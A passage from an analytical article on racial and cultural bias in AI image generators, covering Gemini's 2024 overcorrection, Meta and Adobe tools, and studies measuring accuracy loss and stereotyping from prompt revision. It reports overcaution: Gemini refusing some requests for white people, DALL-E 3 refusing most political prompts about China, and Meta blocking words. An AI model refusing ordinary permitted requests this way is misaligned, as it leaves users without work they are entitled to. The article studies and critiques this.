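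Neither cause fully explains the pictures of Australian and German women. Those prompts don't specify race, so a range of races is appropriate, and the complaint was about the proportions. If the screenshots were typical, the correction was also too strong on ordinary prompts, and exempting historical prompts would not have fixed that.

### What Google has not disclosed

*Google says its AI image generator would sometimes overcompensate for diversity*, an Associated Press story carried by WSVN, called Raghavan's account a "partial explanation". Raghavan wrote that Google had "tuned" the feature, which could mean anything from further training to a line of hidden instructions. Google has not published the instructions, if there were any, or the mix of people it was aiming for. It also has not said whether its pre-launch tests included historical prompts, or why the model became more cautious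 "over time" in a product that had been public for three weeks.

Margaret Mitchell, who had co-led Google's Ethical AI team and was by then at Hugging Face, suggested two explanations to the Washington Post. Google might have been adding ethnic terms to prompts, so that "portrait of a chef" became a portrait of an Indigenous chef. Or it might have generated, say, ten images, ranked those with darker skin higher, and shown the top four.

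Ranking can only select from images the generator has already drawn. Imagen 2 would presumably seldom draw a Native American Founding Father unless the prompt asked for one, so words added to the prompt explain the viral images better than ranking does. There is also some direct evidence that words were added. Ars Technica reported that someone had persuaded Gemini to describe such a system, although chatbots can invent descriptions of their own workings. Stronger evidence comes from a screenshot in which a user asked for a picture of the people who founded Fairchild Semiconductor, an early chip company. Gemini declined, but offered a description incorporating "the diverse ethnicities and genders you mentioned". The user had mentioned none, so Google's system had probably added them.

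A rule that added random ethnicities to every prompt would not explain all of Gemini's images. Yascha Mounk, a political scientist writing in The Spectator, reported that Gemini drew Black people when users asked for residents of Nigeria and Asian men when they asked for historical Chinese kings, while the top results for an English king included a woman and a Black man. Such a rule would have varied the Chinese kings too. Tests by a user named Gostev, described in Maginative's *Why Google is Pausing Gemini's Ability to Generate Images*, suggested that Gemini's defaults depended on location and that naming an ethnicity overrode them. That would fit Mounk's examples, but it conflicts with the reported refusals and with the Scandinavian woman.

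Google began restoring images of people in August 2024, six months after the pause, starting with paying subscribers using English. A new model, Imagen 3, replaced Imagen 2. In *New in Gemini*, Google credited technical improvements, better evaluation sets, clear product principles and red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system fail. It still barred photorealistic pictures of identifiable people and said it did not support depictions of minors. Google did not explain there what now determined when Gemini varied the people in a picture, and it gave no test results, so only outside audits of later models can show whether the skew went away.

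### The same pictures from Meta and Adobe

Within weeks of the pause, reporters got similar results from two other companies' image generators. Axios' *Meta AI creates ahistorical images, like Google Gemini* (2024) covered Imagine, the generator built into Instagram and Facebook messages. *Adobe Firefly repeats the same AI blunders as Google Gemini* (Albergotti, 2024) tested Adobe's Firefly with the prompts that had caused problems in Gemini.

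| Subject requested | Gemini | Meta's Imagine | Adobe Firefly |
|---|---|---|---|
| US founders | Native American, Black and Asian men | Diverse groups in many images | Black men and women added |
| Popes | Indian woman, Black man | "Pope" blocked, but "a group of popes" included Black popes | No result reported |
| German soldiers, Second World War | Several races | "Nazi" blocked | Black soldiers |
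| Vikings | Non-white man, Black woman | No result reported | Black Vikings |
| A white person | Some requests refused | No result reported | One old white man as requested, plus three other people |

Like Gemini, Adobe's Firefly lacked this exemption, and it also ignored attributes stated in the prompt. When Albergotti asked for an old white man as a comic-book character, three of the four pictures showed a Black man, a Black woman and a white woman. Adobe's customers had reported this fault in May 2023, nine months before the Gemini controversy. Adobe conceded that the images were "inadvertently off base" but said that Firefly was not meant for realistic pictures of historical events. The fault seems to have lasted, since Firefly also stood out for it in later tests by Friedrich's team.

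Meta's results for founders and popes resembled Google's, but others were stranger. "A group of people in American colonial times" produced a group of Asian women, and "Professional American football players" produced only women. The football pictures were no more varied than an all-male set would have been, because the default had flipped from men to women. Meta's blocked words, which also included "slave", resemble Gemini's excess caution, though a list of banned words applies whatever race the user asks for. PetaPixel's *Meta’s AI Image Generator Accused of Making ‘Woke’ Pictures Like Google* (2024) repeated the prompts a few days later, and this time the founders looked more accurate and the footballers resembled those in an ordinary image search. Meta may have changed the system in between, but the samples are too small to confirm it.

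Thorbecke, in *Meta’s AI image generator really struggles with the concept of interracial couples*, reported for CNN that Meta's Imagine also had trouble drawing partners of different races. This is a failure to follow the prompt, which an excess of diversity cannot explain.

OpenAI's DALL-E 3 had nearly the opposite problem that spring. *Rendering misrepresentation* (Baum and Villasenor, 2024), a Brookings commentary, describes tests of the prompt "a group of rich people". Prompt revision added the word "diverse", and slightly fewer than half of 20 images showed visible variety. When the prompt was only "rich people", the revised version did not mention diversity and the images showed little of it. All 20 images of "a successful person" appeared to show young white men. OpenAI's correction apparently depended on particular trigger words, which left many ordinary prompts uncorrected.

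### How critics explained it

Many critics, mainly on the right, blamed Google's politics, and US federal rules have since cited the episode. Ben Thompson, who writes the business newsletter Stratechery, first accused Google of being timid about bad press. He changed his mind after users published Gemini's written answers, which included one unwilling to help promote meat and another claiming it was hard to say whether Hitler or the repeal of net neutrality had done more harm. He argued that a merely timid company would not have released a product that gave such answers, and he called for Google to remove the staff responsible and those who had let them act, including Pichai. Mind Matters (2024) quoted an anonymous former Google researcher who had told The Free Press that the model was "just a reflection of the people who trained it".

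A modest version of this argument is well supported. Krawczyk openly described diversity as a design aim, and Mounk's examples suggest that the correction affected white subjects more than others. But any correction for a white default would tend to do that, so the asymmetry doesn't show that anyone wanted to falsify history. It would also have been odd for progressive staff to want pictures of racially varied Nazis, since some of the images effectively erased past discrimination, as Ars Technica noted, crediting The Verge. A City Journal article went further and blamed the images on Google's published measures of bias. Those measures may reveal the company's priorities, but Google has not said that it used them to tune this feature.

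The Firefly results also count against the explanation that Google's culture alone caused the problem. Albergotti described Adobe as a more traditional company with little of Google's employee activism, and Adobe trained Firefly on licensed and public-domain images. But the two companies could still have shared the same assumptions about diversity, so the comparison doesn't rule out a political explanation.

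Albergotti blamed technical errors in the model's guardrails and thought nobody at Google had set out to produce a female pope. Casey Newton took a similar view in Platformer's *Google hits pause on Gemini’s people pictures*. He considered it reasonable to aim for varied results, since a chatbot usually has no information about which people its user expects to see and variety raises the chance that one result will suit. He thought the refusals were probably a bug. Dave Willner, formerly head of trust and safety at OpenAI, told him that Google's staff had probably lacked the time and resources to do the job properly. The Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson, quoted in The Flip Side's *Google Gemini*, blamed Pichai for putting growth ahead of checks on the company's products.

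Google's later promises support the charge of carelessness. In his memo, Pichai committed the company to better launch processes, "robust evals" and red-teaming. The statistician Nate Silver objected that requests for Vikings or ice hockey players were "the base case, not an edge case", so even brief testing should have exposed the problem. He concluded that Gemini was behaving as instructed. His point about testing is strong, but a general instruction to vary people doesn't show that Google wanted Gemini to vary Vikings. Carelessness can explain why nobody caught the errors before launch, but explaining why they ran mostly in one direction also requires the diversity aim.

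In an essay for Time, Mitchell argued that developers should list the foreseeable uses of a system, including misuse, and work out what it should do in each. In her account, Google had foreseen that too many white faces would cause a scandal but had not planned for people who wanted historical pictures, so it took a "one size fits all" approach. She guessed that the employees best able to anticipate such uses had too little power. Google had fired Mitchell, and she offered no inside evidence about the Gemini team.

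Her account closely matches the missing exemption that Raghavan described. It fits less well with the strong skew in pictures of present-day German women, and Mounk's example of Chinese kings suggests that Gemini did not treat every request alike.

In *Has Google gone too woke?*, the psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus also argued that Gemini failed to handle context, and called it "lousy software". He wrote that a sensible system would draw different people for "CEOs from the 1950s" and "CEOs from the present", and would ask the user when it was unsure. He thought this was well beyond the AI of the time. Judging by OpenAI's later tests, he was too pessimistic, since DALL-E 3, which was released before Gemini's image generator, usually got historical prompts right.

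## How much historical accuracy does a request for diversity cost?

In *The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2024) ran the first systematic test of how often a diversity intervention distorts history, which the Gemini screenshots couldn't show. They prompted two generators for pictures of people who took part in real events, with and without a request for diversity, and compared the faces with each group's actual demographic composition. They didn't test Gemini because Google had paused its generation of pictures of people.

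### How the DoFaiR benchmark works

The test set, DoFaiR (Demographic Factuality Representation), has 756 entries, 600 on race and 156 on gender. Each entry names a historical event and a group of people who took part in it. It also gives the group's dominant race or gender and lists every race or gender present.

Wan and colleagues built the set mostly with automated tools. They told GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, to list famous events for many combinations of period, culture and majority group, and to name three kinds of participant in each event. Because the majority groups vary, the set can also be used to detect when a generator depicts non-white people as white. A program then searched Wikipedia for passages about the participants, and GPT-4o used those passages to label each kind of participant. Two volunteers checked 130 entries and judged about 93% of the labels correct.

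The plain prompt was for the faces of representative people from the group. One diversity version added a direct request for people from diverse racial or gender groups. Another added a reminder that anyone can hold the role irrespective of race or gender. Fraser's team had found that similar wording worked as a request for darker skin. DALL-E 3 and Stable Diffusion 2.0 generated the images. The FairFace classifier then detected the faces and labeled each with a perceived gender and one of seven races: White, Black, Indian, East Asian, Southeast Asian, Middle Eastern or Latino.

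To see how the scoring works, suppose a generator draws five of the American founders, who were all white, as three white men, a Black man and an East Asian man.

- Dominant accuracy is the share of the seven races for which the image is right about whether that race is the most common. White is the most common here, as it should be, so the score is 7/7, or 100%.
- Presence accuracy is the share for which the image is right about whether the race appears at all. It is right about white people and about the four absent races, and wrong about the other two, so the score is 5/7, or 71%.
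- Diversity divergence is the number of races in the image minus the number in the real group, divided by seven. Here it is (3 − 1)/7, or +29%.

Wan and colleagues average each score over all the images, and for gender they divide by two instead of seven. They also report an F1 score, which is another way to combine the same errors about who is present.

Divergence has a sign, like the signed gap, but it depends only on the number of groups, not on which groups appear or in what shares. If an image showed all five founders as Black, divergence would be zero, because both the image and the real group contain one race. Presence accuracy would still be 71% even though every founder's race was wrong, so a very inaccurate picture can get a seemingly respectable accuracy score.

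### What the diversity wording changed

Both kinds of wording made DALL-E 3's pictures more varied and less accurate:

| Wording added | Race: presence accuracy | Race: divergence | Gender: presence accuracy | Gender: divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.90% | +18.98% | 78.36% | +5.22% |
| Direct request | 56.63% | +28.44% | 71.68% | +21.33% |
| Reminder | 56.39% | +31.01% | 69.72% | +21.13% |

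A racial divergence of 18.98% amounts to 1.3 races too many per image. The direct request raised that surplus to 2.0, and the reminder raised it to 2.2.

The averages also reveal how many races the generator wrongly added and how many it wrongly left out. If an image adds F races that were not in the real group and omits M that were, then

presence accuracy = 1 − (F + M)/7

divergence = (F − M)/7

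Solving for F and M gives 1.9 wrongly added races and 0.6 omitted ones per image for the plain prompt, 2.5 and 0.5 for the direct request, and 2.6 and 0.4 for the reminder. The diversity wording added somewhere between six and fifteen wrong races for every right one it restored, though in principle such wording could improve accuracy by restoring people whom a white default leaves out.

The majority in the picture changed less often. With either wording, DALL-E 3's dominant accuracy fell from 77% to 72% for race and from 83% to 81% for gender. Replacing the right majority race with a wrong one lowers an image's score by 2/7, or 29 points, so the fall for race is equivalent to about one image in six switching.

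Stable Diffusion's presence accuracy for race fell somewhat less, from 63.70% to 58.56% with the direct request and to 60.79% with the reminder.

Wan and colleagues also compared DALL-E 3's results for each entry before and after adding the wording. On race, 55% of entries became more varied, and presence accuracy fell in 64% of those, or about a third of all race entries. On gender, about a quarter of entries became both more varied and less accurate.

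Some of the images counted as errors are arguably what the prompt requested. A user who asks for racially diverse founders may want an imagined history, in which case a mixed group is correct, but DoFaiR still scores it as wrong. The results are more worrying for hidden interventions like the one OpenAI used in DALL-E 2, because a user who mentioned only the event did not ask for the demographics to be changed.

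### Checking the headline figures

Wan and colleagues summarize their results as a 181.66% rise in divergence and an 11.03% fall in accuracy. The rise is the average of four relative increases for DALL-E 3: 50% and 63% for race, and 309% and 305% for gender. The gender increases dominate the average because they start from a base of only 5.22%. In absolute terms, the wording added about a third of a gender category per image, compared with at least two-thirds of a racial category. The average increase for race alone, 57%, is a better guide to the fault that made Gemini notorious.

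The gender results probably contain a copying error. With the direct request, DALL-E 3 and Stable Diffusion have identical scores to two decimal places on all four measures, which is very unlikely for two different generators. The average increase of 181.66% includes the doubtful DALL-E 3 row, and without it the average of the other three increases is 139%. The correct value may still be close to the printed one, because the reminder gave DALL-E 3 almost the same gender divergence.

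For DALL-E 3, the same calculation gives an average fall of 11.35%, not the published 11.03%. Relative to the plain prompt, its presence accuracy fell by 12.7% and 13.1% for race and by 8.5% and 11.0% for gender. The published figure matches the fall for gender with the reminder alone, so it may be a small error. The average loss was 8.0 percentage points.

The baseline raises a larger doubt, because it already had 1.3 races too many per image before anyone asked for diversity. OpenAI's prompt revision may have contributed, since Wan's team ran DALL-E 3 with default settings. FairFace's mistakes could also explain some of the surplus. *FACT-OR-FAIR* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) compared FairFace's labels with human judgements on 100 generated images and found an error rate of about 20% for race and 2% for gender. At that rate, if errors are independent, FairFace would assign at least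 one face to another race in about two-thirds of pictures of five white people.

*Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) more recently put FairFace's accuracy on race at 95–96%, which would lower that chance to about one in five. But its check left out the Middle Eastern and Latino categories, which DoFaiR uses and which classifiers often confuse with others.

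Misclassification is a weaker explanation for the rise after the wording was added, because FairFace classified both sets of images. It could still contribute if the wording led DALL-E 3 to draw more people, since each extra face could be mislabeled.

### Giving the generator the facts first

Wan and colleagues first tried telling a language model to "think step by step" about the prompt before DALL-E 3 generated an image. This recovered most of the lost accuracy on race but little of it on gender. Even when the model correctly identified that only men had taken part in an event, the diversity wording could still lead it to plan ways to change the gender mix in the image.

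Wan's team proposes a remedy, fact-augmented intervention, that asks the language model about the group's make-up. The model either writes down what it already knows about who took part or uses passages retrieved from Wikipedia. These facts then go into DALL-E 3's prompt with the diversity wording. The team could not test the remedy on Stable Diffusion 2.0 because it failed to produce meaningful images from the longer prompts.

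In the table below, the first number in each pair is for the direct request and the second is for the reminder.

| Added to the diversity wording | Race: presence accuracy | Race: divergence | Gender: presence accuracy | Gender: divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning | 64.8% / 62.9% | +21.1% / +23.5% | 70.0% / 71.8% | +22.3% / +22.6% |
| Recalled facts | 66.1% / 60.9% | +22.0% / +26.3% | 80.2% / 78.1% | +3.9% / +10.4% |
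| Retrieved facts | 68.6% / 69.5% | +15.0% / +14.4% | 77.5% / 79.3% | +8.5% / +0.9% |

For race, retrieved facts raised accuracy above the 64.9% that DALL-E 3 reached with the plain prompt. Recalled facts were less dependable, and with the reminder they left accuracy on race below both the plain prompt and step-by-step reasoning. Even in the best result on race, the average image is wrong about two of the seven groups.

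The retrieval version also had an unfair advantage because it searched Wikipedia with queries built the same way as those Wan's team had used to label the entries. A misleading passage could put the same mistake in both the prompt and the label, and DoFaiR would score it as correct. Retrieval would presumably help less with events that Wikipedia covers poorly.

DoFaiR contains no open prompts such as "a doctor", so it also can't show whether the remedy keeps variety where it is appropriate. Friedrich and colleagues tested their similar method on both open and restricted prompts.

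### Whether the loss is unavoidable

Huang and colleagues, a team that includes two of DoFaiR's creators, proved that accuracy and diversity conflict under certain conditions. Suppose that a question has k possible groups as answers, only one of them correct, and that a generator draws the correct group in a fraction a of its images. They measure diversity by entropy, scaled so that it is 0 when every image shows the same group and 1 when all groups appear equally often. Diversity then cannot exceed

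−[(1 − a) log((1 − a)/(k − 1)) + a log a] / log k

With four groups, a generator that is accurate 25% of the time can reach the maximum diversity score of 1. The highest possible score falls to 0.90 at 50% accuracy, 0.31 at 90%, and zero at 100%. Moderate accuracy therefore limits diversity only slightly, and most of the loss comes above 50%.

The limit applies when the same prompt calls for both diversity and historical accuracy. If a system can tell which prompts call for which, it can draw varied doctors and all-white American founders without sacrificing either.

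Actual generators fell short of the limit. Huang's team took 19 US statistics, such as the unemployment rate, and asked four generators for a portrait of a person representing the highest or lowest rate. On race, where random guessing would score 25%, DALL-E 3 was right 30% of the time, and Midjourney, SDXL-Turbo and FLUX 1.1 Pro scored between 22% and 26%.

The team also used prompts where no group should be favoured, such as a request for a person likely to shoplift. On a 100-point fairness scale for race, DALL-E 3 scored 85 and FLUX 1.1 Pro scored 30. FLUX thus had little variety as well as factual accuracy no better than chance, so it could improve either without worsening the other.

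The factual half of this test gives a generator a perfect score only if every portrait shows the group with the highest rate, even when another group's rate is almost the same. A developer might reasonably regard such uniform portraits as stereotyping. DoFaiR's definition of accuracy is easier to defend because it concerns who took part in a particular event.

### Historical accuracy in later tests

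Generators also misrepresent the past when nobody asks for diversity. De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić (2025), in *Synthetic History*, generated 30,000 images of a person doing one of 100 everyday activities, such as farming or listening to music, in ten periods between the 17th and 21st centuries. They used three open models: Stable Diffusion XL, Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1 Schnell. No records give the race and gender of everyone who farmed or cooked in the 17th century, so the researchers used GPT-4o's estimate of a plausible mix for each activity and period as the target.

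White people were generally over-represented, though less so in images of the 21st century. In images of religion and farming, however, the share of non-white people was sometimes well above the estimate. FLUX.1 drew too many men cooking, an activity that GPT-4o estimated was done mostly by women until the 20th century. It also drew too many women in scenes of education in the 17th and 18th centuries, where GPT-4o estimated mostly men. An excess of women or non-white people in a historical picture therefore does not prove that there was a diversity intervention. De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić suspect that the models reproduced associations between activities and groups in their training data.

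GPT-4o's estimates are a weak benchmark for historical accuracy. De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić could check them against published statistics in only three areas, where they differed by an average of 4.6 points. Those checks covered gender and continents, but not race. The prompts also don't name a country, and the demographics of people who cooked in the 17th century depended heavily on where they lived.

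The same images contained many anachronisms, such as headphones in the 18th century and a laptop in the 1930s. An automated check flagged 20% of Stable Diffusion 3's images of the 19th century and 25% of those of the 1930s. The check agreed with human judges 75% of the time, so the exact rates are uncertain. But the errors suggest that these models depict historical periods poorly in general, which may partly explain why they also show the wrong mix of people.

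Diversity interventions can make images less historically accurate. *FairImagen* tests prompts for roles historically tied to one gender, such as "blacksmith". Most of the methods it compares still produced mainly men. The FairImagen method and a rival, FairPrompt, produced more women, which the paper acknowledges contradicts the historical facts.

Newer generators are more accurate about what things looked like. *FAGER* (Lim, Ham and colleagues, 2026) scored four of them on 99 history prompts. A language model listed the visible facts each prompt implied, such as the Statue of Liberty's copper-brown colour in 1890, and a reference photograph helped to confirm them. Another model checked the generated image against each fact. The score is the percentage of facts shown correctly, with half marks where the image was unclear.

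| Generator | Score on history prompts |
|---|---|
| Google's Nano Banana Pro | 87.8 |
| FLUX.2-dev | 76.9 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 74.6 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 68.9 |

Google's model had the best score, two years after Gemini generated historically inaccurate images of popes. Between the open models FLUX.1-dev and FLUX.2-dev, the score for catalogue products rose from 62 to 85, while the score for history rose by only two points.

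Fact-augmented intervention supplies facts before an image is drawn, but Lim and colleagues also used the checker's findings to correct images afterward. One round of corrections raised FLUX.1-dev's history score from 74.6 to as much as 81.2, which is higher than its successor's score. Some of that gain may come from tailoring the images to the checker, because the same system wrote the corrections and graded the results. When Lim and colleagues paired real historical pictures with inaccurate DALL-E 3 versions, the checker scored the inaccurate version higher in 17% of pairs.

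FAGER's scores cover visual facts in general and do not separate race or gender. The closest evidence on newer commercial systems is still OpenAI's own test of GPT-4o's image generator on prompts such as "the founding fathers". Neither test added a request for diversity to its prompts, so neither shows whether the loss of historical accuracy that Wan's team measured in DALL-E 3 has shrunk.

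## When images move away from the Western default, what replaces it?

Prompt revision can replace the Western default with stock symbols of another place. Urman, Lichtenegger and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems*, examined the revised prompts that language models write from users' requests before an image is generated. When a user requested an opposition politician in Australia, the revised prompt for DALL-E 3 put the politician in front of the Sydney Opera House and added a koala. A request for a person doing sports in Egypt became a prompt for a runner beside the Nile, with pyramids in the background.

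Most earlier audits of cultural bias examined only the finished images, which can't show whether a stereotype came from the image model or from words added to the prompt.

### How the WORLDVIEW audit works

The team's test set, WORLDVIEW, starts from 280 short English prompts about everyday life, such as "a living room", with 20 for each of 14 subjects, including housing, religion and policing. Researchers from 12 national backgrounds wrote the prompts together to avoid wording that assumed a Western setting. Each prompt appears once with no place named and once for each of 31 pairings of a place with a language used there. For example, "a living room in Italy" is written in Italian, and Switzerland has separate versions in German, French and Italian. That makes 280 + 280 × 31 = 8,960 prompts in 15 languages.

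Urman and colleagues sent all the prompts to three commercial systems that show developers the revised prompts: DALL-E 3 in January 2025, Google's Imagen 4 in March 2026 and OpenAI's GPT-Image-1.5 in April 2026. They had planned to include xAI's system, but xAI stopped disclosing its revised prompts around that time.

Their first score measures markedness, meaning how far a system's treatment of a place departs from its treatment of the unnamed default. A program converts each revised prompt into a vector. If b is the vector for a revised prompt with no place named, and c the vector for the same prompt with a place, then

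markedness = 1 − cos(b, c)

The cosine is 1 when the two vectors point the same way and falls as they diverge. For example, b = (1, 0) and c = (0.8, 0.6) have a cosine of 0.8, so the markedness is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. A place's score is the average over its prompts. Low scores show which places the system treats almost as if no place had been named. A high score isn't a fault in itself, since a living room in Cairo should differ from one in Chicago.

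The second score measures flattening, the reduction of a culture to a few signs repeated whatever the subject. For each context, the researchers collected the words that the revision had added and ranked them with a standard weighting that favours words common in that context and rare in the others. Words in the top quarter of a system's scores count as distinctive. Then

flattening = (prevalence + spread) / 2

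Prevalence is the share of the added vocabulary that is distinctive. Spread is the share of prompts that received at least one of the ten most distinctive words. Suppose a system adds 100 different words to 280 prompts about an invented country, and 20 of them are distinctive. If at least one of the top ten appears in 252 prompts, prevalence is 20%, spread is 90% and flattening is 0.55. If at least one appears in only 112 prompts, mostly about food and festivals, spread falls to 40% and flattening to 0.30.

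A weakness of the flattening score is that a system that used many accurate local words would also have high prevalence. Urman and colleagues therefore also read the distinctive words to judge whether they were stereotypes.

### Least marked and most flattened

The United States had the lowest markedness in all three systems, at 0.21 to 0.31. Britain came next, at 0.24 to 0.35, followed by Germany. Finland, when prompted in Finnish, scored highest, reaching 0.47 in DALL-E 3, and Middle Eastern and North African contexts scored nearly as high.

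Language may account for part of this ranking. The prompts that name no place are in English, as are the American and British ones. GPT-Image also returned about half of its revised prompts in other languages, which the researchers had to translate before comparing them. A fragment of a Finnish word appears in GPT-Image's list of distinctive words for Finland.

Switzerland and the Nordic countries, all rich and European, were the most flattened. All three Swiss contexts scored above 0.48 in every system, and Finland in Swedish reached 0.55 in GPT-Image. Only 15–22% of the words added in these contexts were distinctive, but at least one of the top ten appeared in 77–96% of prompts. The United States, Germany and Romania were the least flattened. China and Ukraine had more distinctive vocabularies, which the systems mostly used only in relevant prompts. Flattening therefore does not separate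 Western countries from non-Western ones.

These are the highest-ranked words for five countries, with plurals merged:

| Country | DALL-E 3 | GPT-Image-1.5 | Imagen 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egypt | pyramid, palm, sphinx, desert | pyramid, palm, Arab, desert | pyramid, koshary, palm, felucca |
| Mexico | cactus, mariachi, sombrero, papel picado | papel picado, Talavera, mural, tacos | papel picado, mariachi, colonial, Talavera |
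| Saudi Arabia | desert, abaya, thobe, dune | Arab, desert, thobe, palm | ghutra, thobe, abaya, desert |
| Finland (in Finnish) | winter, snow, lake, northern | Nordic, snowy, winter, snow | pine, Nordic, snow, birch |
| United States | skyscraper, suburban, eagle, lawn | suburban, porch, autumn, overhead | cab, suburban, brownstone, skyscraper |

Some of these words are cruder than others. Koshary, a dish of rice, lentils and pasta, is ordinary food in Egypt, and GPT-Image's top ten for Mexico includes cut-paper bunting (papel picado) and Talavera pottery but not the sombrero. The greater problem is that the words appear even when the subject doesn't call for them. Saudi Arabia got deserts and thobes (men's long robes) across all 14 subjects, and Finland got snow in prompts about advertising and politics. Because the researchers removed the names of cities and landmarks before ranking the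 words, the lists probably understate how often the systems add famous sights.

In some cases the generator produced no image. DALL-E 3 refused 72% of the political prompts about mainland China and 66% of those about Taiwan, compared with under 17% for the English-speaking contexts.

### Testing whether the added words change the picture

Depending on the system, 33% to 46% of the distinctive features in the pictures were already distinctive in the revised prompts. That doesn't show that the revised prompts caused them, since an image model might put pyramids in pictures of Egypt even if the prompt didn't mention them.

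Urman and colleagues therefore gave both the original prompts and GPT-Image's revised versions to two open generators that have no revision step, SDXL Lightning and FLUX.2-dev. They kept all other settings the same, so any consistent difference between the two sets of pictures came from the revision. Another model then described each picture, and the researchers counted how often words appeared in the descriptions. The table shows the share of descriptions that mention each feature, before and after revision.

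| Country and feature | SDXL Lightning | FLUX.2-dev |
|---|---|---|
| Britain: Union Jack | 1.8% → 17.9% | 11.7% → 39.8% |
| Britain: double-decker bus | 1.1% → 12.8% | 5.5% → 16.1% |
| Australia: desert | 1.5% → 9.6% | 0% → 14.3% |
| India: kurta (a long shirt) | no significant change | 7.8% → 16.7% |
| United States: suburban setting | no significant change | 1.8% → 12.9% |

Prompt revision raised markedness for all four countries in FLUX.2-dev and for every country except India in SDXL Lightning. India differed because both generators already drew stock symbols such as bindis and curry from the original prompts. Revision added others, including marigolds and the Taj Mahal. The image model and the revision step can therefore introduce different stereotypes, and removing one set would leave the other.

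Flattening rose most for Britain, by 34% in SDXL Lightning and 52% in FLUX.2-dev, and hardly changed for the United States in FLUX.2-dev. Several published flattening scores for this test are above 1, which is impossible for an average of two shares. The researchers probably added the shares without halving the result, an error that would not affect the percentage changes.

This is good evidence that revision causes some of the stereotyping, but the test covered only four of the 31 contexts, all in English, and the revisions came from one small language model, GPT-5.4-nano. The test measured how the revised text affects two other generators, not GPT-Image itself. A further check on Switzerland separated the effects of translating and revising a prompt. Translation mostly changed details with no cultural meaning, such as billboards, while revision added fondue and lederhosen, though lederhosen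 are more typical of Bavaria and Austria.

### Was a debiasing instruction responsible?

The WORLDVIEW audit shows how a stereotype can replace a Western default, but it does not show that an attempt to reduce bias caused this. Prompt revision also translates requests and adds detail to make pictures more interesting, so a language model told only to make "a lawyer in Finland" more vivid might well add the snow-dusted buildings that GPT-Image's revision supplied. The users in this test also named the country themselves, so their own words moved the picture away from the default. Isolating the effect of a debiasing instruction would require running the same language model with and without it, which Urman and colleagues did not do.

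DALL-E 3's revised prompt for "a family," with no place named, looks like a trace of a diversity instruction. It describes an East Asian mother, a white father, a Black girl, a South Asian boy and a Middle Eastern toddler having a picnic in a park, with a checked blanket, sandwiches and lemonade. The scene would look ordinary in an American suburb. If this example is typical, the default closest to the United States is a racially mixed version of American life, and the correction varied people's ethnicity without changing the culture.

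For China, DALL-E 3's ten most distinctive words include Han, Uighur, Hui, Zhuang, Manchu and Tibetan, all names of ethnic groups. None of them appears in the top ten for the other two systems. A language model instructed to vary people's ethnicity might produce such a list by applying that instruction within China. More than 90% of China's people are Han, so if the model chose among these groups evenly, it would greatly over-represent the minorities. Urman and colleagues did not report how often each name appeared, so a signed gap cannot be calculated.

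### Flags, costumes and repeated faces

Zhao and Liu (2025), in *Visual Orientalism in the AI Era*, examined AI-generated pictures of 12 countries. Their title refers to Edward Said's argument that Western writing portrayed the East as exotic and stuck in the past. They gave GPT-Image-1, Midjourney and Google's Nano Banana 11 prompts per country, such as "women in China", and generated one picture per prompt with each, 396 in all. They then used four AI models to count political symbols, such as flags and government buildings, and cultural symbols, such as ethnic clothing and religious architecture.

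Pictures of the seven non-Western countries contained an average of 4.0 cultural symbols, against 2.9 for the five Western ones. The difference was largest for festivals, at 6.8 against 4.4, while pictures of cities had nearly the same number in both groups. In non-Western countries, pictures of women contained more cultural symbols than pictures of men (3.9 against 2.5), but in Western countries the numbers were almost the same.

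Zhao and Liu also combined their measures into a single score, which is positive when political symbols dominate and negative when cultural ones do. Only the United States (+0.17) and Britain (+0.02) scored above zero. Germany (−0.49) and France (−0.44) scored about the same as South Korea (−0.48) and Russia (−0.45). Zhao and Liu conclude from these scores that a division between the two core English-speaking countries and everyone else has replaced the old one between West and East.

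That conclusion depends heavily on flags. The coders rated a flag's prominence, F, from 0 to 4, and it enters the score twice, once as a sign of sovereignty and once because its absence counts as exotic:

0.4 × F/4 + 0.3 × F/4 = 0.175F

The average rating was 2.13 for the United States and 0.31 for France, so flags account for 0.32 of the 0.61 points between them. The generators may have learned from photographs that Americans often display their flag. A picture of a French office with no flag isn't exotic in the ordinary sense. This may also explain why Germany looks exotic in this study but close to the default in WORLDVIEW.

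The samples are small too. There are only 36 festival pictures, but the statistical test on them uses 144 observations, apparently because it counts each of the four coders' ratings separately. That makes the result look more certain than it is.

Zhao and Liu say GPT-Image-1 was the least biased of the three generators because OpenAI had explicitly tried to debias it. It did have the smallest average difference between Western and non-Western countries across their five measures, but it had the largest difference on their index of the balance between political and cultural symbols. The study therefore provides no clear evidence that debiasing made the pictures more or less stereotyped.

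Users who get a Western picture may try to correct it with an image editor. *Exposing Blindspots* simulated this by giving image editors the same instruction five times in a row, to change the picture to represent a subject in a particular country. Seventeen people with inside knowledge of the six countries rated the pictures of their own country from 1 to 5 on image quality and cultural representation. The table shows the average change across five image editors, calculated from the published results for each one.

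| Country | Change in rating after five edits |
|---|---|
| Nigeria | −55% |
| United States | −54% |
| China | −50% |
| South Korea | −47% |
| India | −20% |
| Kenya | −17% |

American pictures got worse almost as much as Nigerian ones, so repeated editing seems to damage pictures in general, not only those of non-Western countries. Ratings barely changed for most countries with Stable Diffusion 3.5, but often fell by more than 60% with the other four editors. A standard automatic measure of how well a picture fits its prompt rose by 0.7% on average over the same five edits, so a developer who relied on it would have missed the decline.

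In another test from the same study, two editors restyled whole scenes for a different country. Scenes restyled for the United States remained photographs, but those for other countries often turned into drawings or paintings.

Faces can also become repetitive. In *AI-generated faces influence gender stereotypes and racial homogenization*, AlDahoul, Rahwan and Zaki (2024) generated 1,000 pictures for each of six racial groups with Stable Diffusion XL and measured how similar the faces in each group were. White faces varied most. Middle Eastern faces varied least, with an average similarity of 0.61 on a scale where 1 means identical. Nearly all the Middle Eastern men had beards, brown skin and traditional dress.

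This matters for corrections that only adjust each group's share of the images. AlDahoul and colleagues built SDXL-Inc, which randomly chooses among 12 adapted versions of the generator, one for each combination of race and gender, and produces nearly equal shares of each racial group. But they trained each version on Stable Diffusion XL's own pictures of that group, so the version for Middle Eastern men was trained on the same repetitive faces. They did not test whether SDXL-Inc's images were also repetitive. If they were, the correction would equalize the groups' shares while showing the same stereotype to more people.

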